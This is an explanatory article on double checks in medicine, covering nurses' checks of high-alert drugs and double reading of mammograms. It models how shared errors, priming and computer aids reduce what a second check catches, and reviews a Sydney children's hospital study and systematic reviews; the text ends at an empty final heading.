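# Independent and shared double checks of computer-aided decisions in medicine

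## What a double check is and what makes it independent

In medicine, a double check is a second look at a decision before anyone acts on it. A nurse draws up a dose of insulin, and a colleague checks the syringe before the injection. Two radiologists each judge the same breast X-ray. Hospitals pay for the extra work because people make mistakes, and a second person may notice what the first one missed. Machines now do part of the checking in both settings. Scanners compare a drug's barcode with the order, infusion pumps warn of doses outside set limits, and image-reading software marks suspicious areas on a scan.

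The second checker often already knows the first answer, because a colleague has said it aloud or a computer has displayed it. How much does a second check then add, and when is it worth hiding the first answer? Researchers have measured the effect of knowing the first answer in two fields, nurses' checks of dangerous drugs and radiologists' readings of mammograms.

### Giving a high-alert drug

Nurses' double checks mostly concern high-alert medications, which are especially likely to cause serious harm when given wrongly. Examples are insulin, chemotherapy and heparin, which prevents blood clots. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit organisation, publishes a widely used list of these drugs. According to ISMP's *High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024), mistakes with them may be no more common than with other drugs, but they do more harm.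 ISMP updates the list with experience. For example, it added injections of tranexamic acid, a drug against bleeding, after a survey, error reports and expert review, according to AHRQ PSNet's *ISMP's List of High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024).

On a hospital ward, a prescriber writes an order that names the patient, the drug, the dose, the route and the timing. The nurse follows the order using a medication administration record, on paper or on a screen. Open RN's *Basic Concepts of Administering Medications*, a chapter of a nursing textbook, teaches nurses to compare the drug with that record three times: when taking the package from the cart or dispensing cabinet, before pouring or drawing up the dose, and at the bedside. For insulin and some other high-alert drugs, a second nurse also checks before the first one draws up the dose. Where the ward uses barcodes, the nurse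 also scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and the scanner displays an error message if the drug or the time does not match the record.

Each comparison covers the "five rights": the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. Nursing schools have taught them since at least the Second World War, though nobody knows who devised them, according to ECRI's *The Myth of the Five Rights for Safe Medication Administration*. Open RN adds correct documentation as a sixth right and mentions versions with ten. In *The Five Rights of Medication Administration*, Federico cites Judy Smetzer of ISMP, who objected that the rights are broad goals with no guidance on how to reach them. Her objection also applies to double checks, because two nurses can each confirm the "right dose" either by looking at the syringe or by calculating the dose from the order, and only the calculation checks the arithmetic.

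The second nurse can check much more than the five rights. In the template in ISMP's *Independent Double Checks*, the second nurse first checks against the order and then makes judgements, such as whether the drug fits the diagnosis, whether the dose suits the patient's weight and laboratory results, and whether the test result used to set the dose belongs to this patient. For an infusion, the second nurse also checks the pump settings and the port where the line goes in. Health PEI's *Performing an Independent Double Check* (2025), guidance for hospitals in the Canadian province of Prince Edward Island, has a shorter list: identity, drug, concentration, pump programming and line attachment.

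Staff do not always agree on what a second signature confirms. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* describes an English hospital trust whose policy was meant to have the second clinician confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings. The nurses in the focus group thought the second signature covered only the contents of the bag or syringe.

### What the second checker must not know

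In an independent double check, the second checker does not know what the first checker, or the machine, concluded. In a primed double check, the first checker has told or shown the second what to expect. In a shared check, both checkers have seen the same prior answer, from a colleague or a machine, before deciding. That answer can come from outside the pair, as when two nurses read the same calculated dose off a screen without telling each other anything.

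Published guidance mostly agrees on the main requirement for independence. Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara (2012), in *Double checking the administration of medicines*, give the example of doing a calculation without knowledge of any earlier one. A policy from WVU Medicine (2019), an American hospital system, requires two clinicians to work apart and then compare results. Shared Health's *Performing an Independent Double-Check by Visual Verification*, a poster for staff in Manitoba, sets out the same sequence for calculations. The two checkers can therefore talk once the second has settled on an answer.

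The rule guards against confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects to see. ISMP warns that a person who suggests what the checker should find can lead both people to make the same error.

Health PEI advises nurses who work alone to do the first check, do another task, and then check again. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service, which advises the English health service on medicines, accepts a similar arrangement and calls it an independent second check. This doesn't meet the definition above, because the nurse still knows the first answer, even if the break has weakened the memory of it.

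Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, argue that independence means different things for different tasks. They define a check as a comparison of information from two sources, such as a prescription and the label on an infusion bag. A double check is the same comparison done twice, and a machine can do one of the two. They treat calculating a dose as a separate activity because it generates new information. Another separate activity is what they call a plausibility review, in which a nurse notices, from their own knowledge, that a prescription makes no sense for the patient.

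A nurse can calculate a dose or count tablets without seeing a colleague's figure, write down the result and then compare the two. But a nurse who compares a label with a prescription has to read one of them first, which creates an expectation about the other. Pfeiffer and colleagues conclude that only calculations can be checked with full independence, and that a good procedure for comparisons can only weaken the expectation. They suggest, for example, reading the digits of a pump's rate from right to left. They would also stop using the term "primed check" and describe each procedure instead. They are right that no comparison is free of expectation, but the term still identifies something ward staff can change, which is whether the first nurse announces the answer.

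Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, analysed 82 policies from English hospital trusts. Fifty-two required the double check to be independent, but only 21 explained how to carry it out or why independence matters. One medication safety officer told them that nurses probably often ask "can you check this morphine?" when the safer question is "what is this?" Records of the check don't show which question the nurse asked. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, note that a documented check may have been anything from separate verification to confirming an answer the second nurse had already been given, and that observers on wards have rarely seen independent checks.

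### One insulin dose, two ways of asking

Insulin lowers blood sugar, and too much of it can kill. Prescribers order it in units, often using a sliding scale, which is a table that converts a blood sugar reading into a dose. In the *Sliding Scale Insulin Order Set* (2017) from Cullman Regional, an American hospital, the dose on the low-dose scale is 4 units for a reading of 251–300 milligrams per decilitre and 6 units for a reading of 301–350.

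Suppose the meter shows 298. The first nurse reads the line below the correct one on the scale and draws up 6 units instead of 4. Hospital policy requires a second nurse to check all insulin, so the first nurse holds out the syringe and asks a colleague, "This is 6 units, right?" The colleague sees the plunger at 6 and agrees. That answer is correct, but both nurses sign and the patient gets 50% more insulin than the scale calls for. ISMP uses a nearly identical question, with 5 units, as its example of a check that does not work.

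Now suppose the first nurse says, "Can you work out the dose for this patient?" and keeps the syringe out of sight. The colleague opens the order, reads 298 on the meter, finds the line on the scale and writes down 4 before they look at the syringe together. The numbers differ, so they stop and go back to the scale. Cleveland Clinic's *CNS Studies Insulin Double-Checking Procedure* describes a routine with similar elements, in which the nurses review the order, the blood sugar result and the dosing rules, verify the syringe and compare its dose with the order.

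Both conversations satisfy a policy that only requires two nurses to check insulin, and both leave the same two signatures. A second nurse who is asked to work out the dose checks whether the patient should get 6 units, whereas the primed question only prompts a check of whether the syringe holds that amount.

The primed check can still catch some errors. If the first nurse had meant to draw up 6 units but drew 8, the colleague could have seen it. This mistake is easy to make because insulin syringes come in several sizes with different markings, and CCBC's *Administering Subcutaneous Medications*, a college nursing text, tells students to read the barrel carefully. The independent check can also miss errors. If the reading of 298 belongs to the patient in the next bed, two nurses who use it to work out the dose separately will arrive at the same wrong dose.

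### Reading a screening mammogram

A mammogram is a low-dose X-ray of the breast. Screening programmes invite women without symptoms every one to three years, depending on the country, to find cancers while they are small. The usual examination takes two views of each breast, one from above and one at an angle from the side. The reader compares these four images with any from earlier rounds and searches for lumps, specks of calcium, distorted tissue and differences between the two breasts. The reader then either clears the woman until her next invitation or recalls her for further tests, such as more X-rays, an ultrasound scan or a biopsy (the removal of a tissue sample). Most recalled women turn out not to have cancer.

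Many European breast screening programmes use double reading, in which two qualified readers each judge the same mammogram. If the second reader cannot see the first one's opinion, the reading is blinded and is therefore an independent double check. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads the images, often with a computer aid.

A programme needs a rule for when two readers disagree. It can recall every woman whom either reader would recall, or it can send disagreements to arbitration, where a third reader or a group decides. Some programmes also arbitrate cases in which both readers chose recall.

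In an invented example of how programmes measure performance, 8 of 1,000 screened women have cancer. One reader recalls 40 women, 6 of whom have cancer.

- Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader catches: 6 of 8, or 75%.
- Specificity is the share of cancer-free women whom the reader correctly clears: 958 of 992, or about 97%.
- The recall rate is 40 of 1,000, or 4%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer: 6 of 40, or 15%.

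A second reader picks out 20 more women, one of whom has cancer. If the programme recalls them all, sensitivity rises to 7 of 8, or 88%. Specificity falls to about 95%, positive predictive value falls to 7 of 60, or 12%, and 19 more healthy women get a worrying letter. Arbitration is meant to keep the recall of the woman with cancer and cancel most of the other extra recalls, though arbitrators can also cancel hers.

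False alarms are much less of a problem on a drug round than in radiology. When two nurses get different doses, they check the order and usually find out within a minute who was right. Two radiologists who disagree have nothing comparable to consult, and they find out only from a biopsy, or a year or two later when a woman they cleared develops symptoms.

### Where the machine comes in

The table below sorts the possible arrangements in both fields by whose answer the second checker has seen before deciding. The second checker always sees the order or the images, so "nobody's" means that they have seen no one's conclusion.

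| Answer already seen | On the ward | In breast screening | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | The second nurse works out the dose from the order | The second radiologist reads without the first one's opinion | Independent |
| The colleague's | The first nurse says "6 units" | The second radiologist sees the first one's decision | Primed |
| The machine's | Both nurses read a dose that software has calculated | Both radiologists see the same computer marks | Shared |
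| Both | The second nurse sees the software's dose and hears the colleague's | The second radiologist sees the marks and the colleague's decision | Primed and shared |

A machine can have three roles in a double check. The first is as a separate checker, whose result is compared with a person's. A barcode scanner has this role when it compares a drug with the order. So does an artificial intelligence (AI) system that reads a mammogram and records a result for or against recall, provided the radiologist decides without seeing that result.

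A machine's output is a prompt when a person sees it before deciding. Computer-aided detection (CAD), the software that preceded today's AI readers, marks possible lumps and clusters of calcium on the image with small symbols. In the standard routine, the radiologist reads the images unaided, then switches the marks on and looks again, so only the first opinion is independent of the machine. Newer AI systems may also outline an area and give a score to that area or to the whole examination. A dose that an electronic record calculates and shows to the nurse is also a prompt.

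A machine used as a sorter determines how many people check each case. A screening programme can have AI score every mammogram for risk, then send those with low scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two. An electronic record that requires a second signature for insulin but not for paracetamol sorts by a simpler rule. A sorting error can leave a case that needed two checkers with only one.

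The same product can fill more than one role. An AI score that has sorted a mammogram into the high-risk group may then appear on the radiologist's screen as a prompt. A scanner that a hospital bought as a separate check also works as a prompt if a nurse sees it accept a drug and only then reads the label.

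## How shared errors reduce what a second check catches

A second checker helps only by catching errors that the first one missed. Suppose a nurse misses 10% of wrong doses and a colleague who checks the same doses also misses 10%. Multiplying the two rates gives the share that gets past both, 1%, only if the wrong doses the nurse missed are no harder to catch than wrong doses in general. ISMP cites studies in which independent double checks caught up to 95% of errors. At that rate, a second check would cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%, but this relies on the same assumption.

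Errors that the first checker misses are often harder to catch. The value of the second check therefore depends on the conditional miss rate, the chance that the second checker misses an error that the first has already missed.

### Two careful checkers who never talk

Suppose nurses in separate rooms check the same 1,000 wrong doses without communicating. Of these errors, 900 are easy to spot and 100 are hard. A hard one might involve a nearly invisible decimal point, or a blood sugar reading that belongs to the patient in the next bed. Each nurse misses 2% of the easy errors (18) and 82% of the hard ones (82), for a total of 100 misses, or 10%.

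The chance that both nurses miss an easy error is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004, which is less than one of the 900. For a hard error, the chance is 0.82 × 0.82, or about 0.67, which is 67 of the 100. In all, both nurses miss 68 of the 1,000 wrong doses, or 6.8%, nearly seven times the rate given by simple multiplication. The second nurse catches only 32 of the 100 errors that the first missed, so the conditional miss rate is 68%.

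The general formula adds a correction to the product:

P(both miss) = (first checker's miss rate × second checker's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures whether the two miss rates rise and fall together from case to case. It is calculated by multiplying the two checkers' differences from their own averages on each case, then averaging the products over all cases. On easy errors both nurses are 8 percentage points below their average, so the product is 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064. On hard errors both are 72 points above it, so the product is 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.5184. Weighting these products by 90% and 10% gives a covariance of 5.8%. Adding the original 1% gives 6.8%.

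Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, apply this formula to a radiologist and a computer that search the same mammogram. They point out that working separately guarantees only that, on any one mammogram, the radiologist's chance of a miss does not depend on what the computer did. Over many mammograms, the two can still fail on the same ones.

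If the second nurse sees the first one's answer and copies it half the time without working anything out, the second nurse also misses every error the first one missed on those doses. The joint miss rate rises to half of 10% plus half of 6.8%, or 8.4%, and the second nurse catches 16 of the errors the first one missed instead of 32. The second nurse's own miss rate is still 10%, because copying an equally good colleague does not change the average, so a hospital that looked at each nurse's record separately would not see the problem.

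### Why two people miss the same errors

The example contains two sources of dependence, hard cases and copied answers. A third is that people may try less hard when they know someone else is checking.

Difficult cases make errors more likely for every checker. ISMP Canada relays a warning about computer screens that display decimal points poorly, which affect the second reader as much as the first. Stress or a lack of time can have the same effect if both checkers experience it at once. Radiology provides direct evidence that readers and software tend to fail on the same images. In a British trial, 50 experienced readers read 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, with and without CAD. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, reanalysed the results and found a strong correlation between the readers' errors and the computer's. The software tended to mark the cancers that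 readers would have recalled anyway, and it failed to mark most of those they missed unaided.

In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a guide to estimating how often people make mistakes, Swain and Guttmann (1980) describe an experiment in an electronics factory. The first inspection found 45% of the defects, and each of the next two found about 15% more. By the sixth round, the inspectors had found essentially everything they were going to find. If every defect had been equally easy to find, the second inspection would have found 45% of the remaining 55%, or about 25% more. The inspectors knew it was an experiment and took it as a challenge, so laziness is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

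Several habits of mind can lead a second checker to repeat the first answer. Anchoring pulls a person's estimate toward a number they have already heard. For example, a radiologist who knows that a colleague rated a shadow as harmless may rate it less suspicious than they would have alone. Confirmation bias can affect perception, as when a nurse reads the expected drug name on a label that shows a different one. People may also defer to the first checker. *Double checking medicines*, a study of why such checks fail, lists deference to authority among the reasons, along with reduced responsibility, automatic processing and lack of time.

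At an assembly plant, Swain and Guttmann saw an inspector and an assembler rely on each other instead of checking independently. The inspector was supposed to look up the correct tightness for a bolt and then watch the assembler tighten it, but asked the assembler for the figure instead. The assembler then watched the inspector's face rather than the meter on the wrench, and stopped when the inspector said it was fine. An analyst who assumed that the inspection caught the expected 90% of errors would have underestimated the failure rate tenfold.

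Psychologists call the loss of effort in groups social loafing. It can occur when people know that someone else is involved, even if they don't know that person's answer. Conte and Jacobs (1997) argue in *Redundant systems influences on performance* that effort depends on how reliable the rest of the system seems. The other checker can also be a machine. According to Gizmodo, Dietlind Helene Cymek and colleagues found that people inspecting circuit boards spotted fewer defects if they were told that a competent robot had already checked the boards.

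Suppose that each of the two nurses signs for a quarter of the doses without looking, and that each skips doses independently of the other. Each nurse then misses 26.5% of the easy errors and 86.5% of the hard ones, and 138 of the 1,000 wrong doses get past both. One nurse who checked every dose would miss 100. The pair loses its advantage over that one nurse once each skips about 16% of the doses.

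Swain and Guttmann dismissed the worry that people grow careless when they expect a check, because they knew of no case in the kind of work they covered where the extra errors outnumbered those the checker caught. Later experiments give more reason to worry. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared the job of watching an automated system made fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer of its failures. Even with their results combined, a team did no better than one person. The team's advantage returned when participants expected feedback on their own performance. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* cites two aviation studies in which teams of two detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did, though reduced effort was only a suspected cause.

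### What hiding the answer can and cannot remove

Blinding the second checker to the first answer removes anchoring on that answer, the expectations it creates and any deference to the person who gave it. In the nurses' example, blinding lowers the joint miss rate from 8.4% to 6.8%. The second nurse catches twice as many errors, but most of the gap between 8.4% and the hoped-for 1% remains, because errors that are hard for the first nurse to spot are also hard for the second.

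Blinding's effect on effort is less clear. A blinded nurse still knows that a colleague is checking the same dose. But a nurse who has to write down a number cannot simply agree with the first answer, and the hospital can use the two separate written answers to tell each nurse what they missed. A blinded radiologist, however, can still clear an image after a glance.

Blinding two people to each other's answers also doesn't remove the influence of a computer's answer that both have seen. Suppose that software misses the same share of easy errors as each nurse does, and the same share of hard ones, and that each nurse independently adopts its answer half the time. Both nurses then copy the software on a quarter of the doses, and 7.6% of errors get past both nurses, compared with 6.8% if neither had seen its answer.

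Sufficiently accurate software can make up for the independence lost when nurses share its answer, at least on the errors it catches. If the software missed only half as many errors as the nurses in each group, the same amount of copying would bring the joint miss rate down to 4.6%. The two nurses' answers would still be less independent than before, but patients would be better off.

### A radiologist with a computer aid

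For a radiologist who uses a computer aid, the product-plus-covariance formula has a practical problem. It treats spotting a suspicious area as a step that the radiologist and the machine perform separately, before the radiologist judges what the area is. Strigini and colleagues doubted that radiologists really work in two steps, or that they judge a marked area as they would have judged it unmarked. They therefore built a second model, which makes no assumption about how the machine affects the reader:

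P(reader misses) = P(machine marks the cancer) × P(reader misses a marked cancer) + P(machine fails to mark it) × P(reader misses an unmarked cancer)

They applied it separately to easy and difficult cancers, with invented numbers of a realistic size.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cancers in routine screening | 90% | 10% |
| Machine fails to mark | 7% | 41% |
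| Reader misses if the machine marked it | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses if the machine did not | 18% | 90% |
| Reader misses overall | 14.3% | 60.5% |

The reader misses 18.9% of all cancers. Suppose engineers can cut the machine's failures tenfold, but only on easy cancers or only on difficult ones. Improving it on difficult cancers helps the reader more, lowering the reader's miss rate to 17.1%, or about 18 more cancers found per 1,000. Improving it on easy cancers lowers the rate only to 18.7%, or about two more found per 1,000, even though the machine would mark 57 more of every 1,000 cancers, compared with 37 more if it were improved on difficult ones.

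The gap between the third and fourth rows, which Strigini and colleagues call an importance index, explains this. A mark lowers the reader's chance of missing an easy cancer by only 4 percentage points, but lowers it by 50 points for a difficult one. With these numbers, even a machine that marked every cancer would leave the reader missing 16.6% of them, because readers sometimes look at a marked cancer and judge it harmless.

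The 50-point gap has two possible explanations, and Strigini and colleagues did not choose between them. Readers may depend on the marks when a cancer is difficult. Or the "difficult" group may mix cancers that both the reader and the machine usually find with others that both usually miss. In that case the reader might be ignoring the machine entirely, and then improving the machine would not help. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to compare readings of the same mammograms with and without the marks.

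The model also implies that miss rates in trials can differ from those in practice. Cancers are far more common in trials than in real screening, and a different share of them may be difficult. If difficult cancers make up 20% of cancers in the trial but 10% in practice, the same reader and machine miss 23.5% of cancers in the trial and 18.9% in practice.

### Putting a number on dependence

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem decades ago. A power station may rely on one operator to close a valve and another to check it, but few plants have records of how often both fail together. Swain and Guttmann's method lets an analyst estimate this without such records. The analyst judges how closely the two actions are linked, picks one of five levels, and uses a formula to convert the second person's ordinary miss rate, *k*, into the miss rate expected when the first person has failed.

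| Level of dependence | Conditional miss rate | If *k* is 10% | If *k* is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 15% | 6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 23% | 15% |
| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 55% | 51% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows that when the two checkers' errors are highly dependent, lowering the second checker's ordinary miss rate from 10% to 1% hardly changes the result.

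Yang and Park (2026) show in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that all five formulas are versions of one, *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*. The weight *a* is 0 for no dependence, 1 for complete dependence, and 5%, 14.3% and 50% for the three levels between. When both checkers have the same miss rate, *a* is the correlation between their misses. It is 64% for the two nurses who never talked and 82% for the pair in which one copied half the time. Both values are above the handbook's "high" level, and hard cases alone produced the first pair's correlation.

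Swain and Guttmann assumed that a person routinely checking someone else's work with a checklist would miss 10% of errors. They assumed 5% for unusual checks, such as a supervisor watching a novice, because they expected the checker to be more alert. They assumed that a second person repeating a routine check would miss half of the errors the first checker had missed, and they counted no benefit from a third person.

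These figures are mostly judgement. Swain and Guttmann tried spacing the middle levels evenly, at about 25%, 50% and 75%, but abandoned this because the jump from zero to low dependence seemed too large. They told analysts to use real data wherever they had any. Yang and Park note that engineers have nevertheless used the formulas unchanged for over four decades. Their own first estimates of the weight, from student operators on a reactor simulator, ranged from 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions. Each estimate comes from at most 16 runs with one or two double failures, and the actions were successive steps in a procedure, not one person checking another. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has developed a newer model based on how a first failure changes the circumstances of later actions. For hospitals, the formulas are most useful for showing how much depends on the weight, which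 hardly anyone has measured.

### When a worse checker is the better choice

If hard cases account for most of the errors that both checkers miss, a hospital should look for a second checker who finds different cases hard. The table compares three candidates for second checker alongside the first nurse, who misses 2% of easy errors and 82% of hard ones.

| Second checker | Misses of easy errors | Misses of hard errors | Own miss rate | Missed by both |
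|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the first | 2% | 82% | 10% | 6.8% |
| Better but similar | 1% | 73% | 8.2% | 6.0% |
| Worse but different | 20% | 20% | 20% | 2.0% |

The last candidate is by far the best partner because most of its misses are easy errors that the first nurse catches. Anyone who tested the candidates one at a time would reject it, because it misses twice as many errors as the first nurse. Strigini and colleagues likewise say that a program especially good at detecting the cancers readers find hardest could be very useful even if it was much worse on the rest. The CAD system in the British trial was closer to the "better but similar" row. It was reportedly up to 90% sensitive, but it did best on the cancers that readers needed the least help finding.

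A different method can also help when people check their own work. Swain and Guttmann use the example of someone checking a tax return. Adding the column of figures from top to bottom again is likely to repeat any mistake, so they assign high dependence to the second check. Adding from bottom to top lowers the dependence, though a badly written 3 that looks like an 8 will still look like one. If the person redoes the sums a day later without looking at the old ones, the arithmetic is close to independent, but an ambiguous instruction on the form will probably mislead them again.

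### The cost in false alarms

The discussion so far has counted only misses, but a second checker also raises false alarms, and these add more to the total when the two checkers make different errors. Suppose two radiologists would each wrongly recall 4% of healthy women, and the programme recalls anyone whom either of them picks. The programme then recalls 4% of healthy women if both radiologists always react to the same harmless shadows, and 7.8% if their false alarms are unrelated.

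Software can add many more alarms. Alberdi and colleagues cite a study in which the CAD system placed an average of 2.06 marks on each case. At that rate, screening 1,000 women would produce about 2,000 marks, though fewer than ten of the women would have cancer. Designers can make such a program miss fewer cancers by setting it to mark more, but at some point the marks become useless to the reader.

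A programme could instead recall only the women whom both checkers pick. This removes most false alarms, but the programme then misses a cancer if either checker does. If radiologists had the miss rates in the last table, two identical ones would miss 13.2% of cancers under this rule, compared with 10% for one alone. The "worse but different" partner, which helped under the earlier rule, would raise the share missed to 28%.

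Arbitration is the usual compromise, but it also works less well when the same cancers are hard for every reader. Suppose that two radiologists with those miss rates disagree, and a third with the same miss rates decides without seeing what the others found. Most of the cancers that only one of them caught are easy, and the third reader keeps nearly all of those. But the third reader also dismisses 82% of the hard ones, so the programme misses 9.3% of cancers, only slightly fewer than the 10% that one radiologist would miss. An arbitrator who can see the exact spot that worried a colleague should do better than this, so hiding the earlier answers from the arbitrator may be unwise.

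## A Sydney children's hospital whose double checks were rarely independent

Hardly anyone has measured how closely one nurse's missed errors are linked to another's. In 2016, researchers at a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney counted how often the second nurse checked a dose without knowing the first nurse's answer, and how many errors reached patients with and without a second check. Those counts are nearly as useful. Over 22 weeks, the researchers watched 298 nurses on nine medical and surgical wards give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children.

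### How the researchers counted checks and errors

Hospital policy required an independent double check for most drugs. It exempted drugs that seemed less risky, such as creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics, unless an enrolled nurse, who has a shorter training than a registered nurse, gave them. The second nurse had to verify the order, the dose for the child's weight, the time of the last dose, the calculation and the prepared drug. The nurses were not to tell each other any details before or during the check. A flow chart set out who did what.

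Seven observers with nursing or pharmacy qualifications each shadowed a randomly chosen nurse and recorded the drug, dose, route and any infusion rate. The observers could not see the children's charts. A reviewer later compared their records with the charts to find medication administration errors other than timing errors. The reviewer did not know which doses had been double-checked, and so could not judge those doses more leniently.

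The observers called a check independent only if the nurses did every visible step independently. They classed the whole check as primed if one nurse passed the other a single detail, and as incomplete if the nurses skipped a step. The primed group therefore includes checks where a nurse only mentioned the drug's name and checks where a nurse read out the finished dose, and the researchers could not tell whether the amount of priming mattered.

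| | Double check required | Double check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses watched | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Independent double check | 36 (1.0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Primed double check | 3,296 (92.5%) | 409 (25.9%) |
| Incomplete or no double check | 231 (6.5%) | 1,161 (73.6%) |
| Errors per 100 doses, double-checked | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses, not double-checked | 71 | 37 |
| Odds ratio for an error (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.65–1.21) | 0.71 (0.54–0.95) |
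| Odds ratio for a more severe error (95% interval) | 0.86 (0.65–1.15) | 0.75 (0.57–0.99) |

Nurses tend to follow the rules more closely when they know someone is watching, so probably no more than 1% of checks were independent on an ordinary day.

### Errors with and without a second nurse

An odds ratio below 1 means that errors were less likely with a double check. The researchers adjusted these ratios for 13 features of the nurses, the children and the circumstances, and for each nurse giving many doses. Severity here means the reviewer's judgment of how much harm an error could have done.

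Where policy required the check, the interval for the odds ratio for errors runs from 0.65 to 1.21, so the data are consistent with a modest benefit, no benefit or a slight harm. The interval is wide partly because only 231 doses went without a full double check, but it rules out a large benefit if the doses were otherwise comparable. If 71% of doses contained an error without a double check, an odds ratio of 0.65, the most favourable value in the interval, would lower that to about 61%, so the second nurse would stop roughly one error in seven.

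The rate of 72 errors per 100 doses is high partly because it includes any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. Some of these errors, such as injecting a drug too fast, can happen after the second nurse has finished the check.

Only 36 of the 3,332 completed checks in the first column were independent, so the researchers pooled them with the primed ones. The result therefore compares primed checking with single checking. A separate analysis of those 36 would not have helped, because an error rate near 72% in so few doses has a margin of about 15 percentage points on either side.

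The doses that missed a required check were not a random sample either. For instance, nurses completed more of the required checks at weekends than on weekdays, and fewer when they used electronic charts. The researchers also counted the study's 104 incomplete checks as no double check. If incomplete checks catch some errors, this choice made full checks look less useful than they were.

The optional checks are harder to interpret. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of the doses that didn't require it, and the error rate for those was 29 per 100, compared with 37 for the rest. Wrong doses accounted for the difference, at 17.3 per 100 with a double check and 29.0 without. Only seven of the 416 checks were independent. If the benefit is real, it came almost entirely from primed checks, which suggests that a check can still help after the first nurse has given away part of the answer.

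One explanation is that a nurse who asks for help voluntarily often has a reason. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, and the researchers suspect that they asked when they felt unsure. A colleague may check more carefully in response to a real doubt than to yet another routine request. The other explanation is that the second nurse made little difference. Nurses were also more likely to ask when they were not multitasking, and someone who takes the time to fetch a colleague may be working more carefully anyway. The researchers adjusted for experience and multitasking, but they did not measure how careful or worried a nurse was.

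### What the checks cost

The observers timed 803 checks, which took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time. The average was 7.9 minutes for intravenous drugs and 5.5 for the others. These figures leave out the time the first nurse spent looking for a colleague.

The hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day, and about 69% of them required a double check. These checks add up to 133 hours of nursing time a day, or nearly 17 eight-hour shifts, and cost about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year. The researchers meant these figures as a rough guide, since they timed only some of the checks.

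The time comes to about 107 hours per 1,000 double checks. Alsulami and colleagues report that in an earlier Australian trial on wards for older people, using one nurse instead of two saved only 17.1 hours per 1,000 doses. Doses for children often need more preparation and arithmetic, which may explain part of the difference.

Whether 107 hours of checking is too much depends on how many errors it prevents and how serious they are. At the favourable end of the interval, the second nurse prevents about one error per hour of checking, which might be worth the time for heparin but not for a mild painkiller. The data are also consistent with the second nurse preventing no errors.

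### Why nurses tell each other the answer

The Sydney policy was explicit, so the common explanation for primed checks, a vague policy, does not fit. The researchers say some nurses may not have read or understood it, but they doubt that more training would change much, and they question whether busy wards can do independent checks on this scale.

One difficulty came from the policy itself, which required the second nurse to check in the presence of the first. Two people looking at the same syringe and chart have to make an effort not to talk about them.

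Nurses also need two signatures, and a primed check is the quickest way to get the second. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's units, describes primed checking as a practice that developed to meet this requirement when people and time were short. Some nurses thought a separate check of a familiar drug was unnecessary. One, who had given the same dose for three shifts, said "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That is a fair point about the prescription, but someone still has to fill the syringe again for each dose.

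Many staff do not think independence matters much. ISMP cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners regarded independence as essential to a double check, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together. It adds that many see the main purpose as sharing responsibility for the drug. A primed check serves that purpose, because both nurses sign for the dose.

Zhao and colleagues describe a similar pattern in interviews with 27 nurses at two Dutch hospitals. The protocol for injections required nurses to calculate and check independently, but they often primed each other. The barriers they named included interruptions, staff shortages and doubts about whether double checks work.

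### Two reviews that found little evidence

Hospitals adopted double checks long before anyone tested them properly. Alsulami and colleagues searched the literature up to October 2010 and found 16 relevant articles, only three of them purely quantitative. Nine mainly reported staff opinions, and in six of those the staff preferred double checking. The only randomised trial on real wards, the Australian one, found fewer errors with two nurses than with one. The reviewers concluded that there was not enough evidence to support or refute double checking.

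One of their sources describes a children's hospital in Glasgow that collected 195 reports of medication errors over 65 months. Staff had double-checked the drug in 130 cases and had not in 58, and in the other seven it was unclear whether they had. These figures can't show whether double-checking reduced errors without the number of doses given with and without a double check. Two-thirds of the reported errors got past a double check, but if staff double-checked nine doses in ten, the checked doses would still have had the lower error rate.

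Koyama and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Sydney study, extended the search to October 2018 in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019). They found 13 studies and rated only three as good. Seven of the 13 compared error rates or error detection, and none measured harm to patients. Five relied wholly or partly on staff to report errors, a method that misses most errors.

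Of the three good studies, one reported only how often nurses carried out the checks. Another, in a Finnish hospital, linked double checks to lower odds of an error (odds ratio 0.44, interval 0.27 to 0.72). The third was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, which the reviewers counted as showing no significant effect. The reviewers concluded that there was too little evidence to say how, when or whether hospitals should double-check.

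Only three of the 13 studies reported whether or how they separated independent checks from primed ones, and none compared the error rates of the two. It is unclear whether even the Finnish study used independent checks. Koyama and colleagues list it among the studies that described their checks as independent, but the Sydney researchers say it did not define double-checking.

The reviewers also report a study in which British observers watched nurses give 2,000 doses in a children's hospital. The nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but double-checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time. According to Pfeiffer and colleagues' analysis, the calculation is the step at which a second person can be fully independent.

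### ISMP's case for fewer checks

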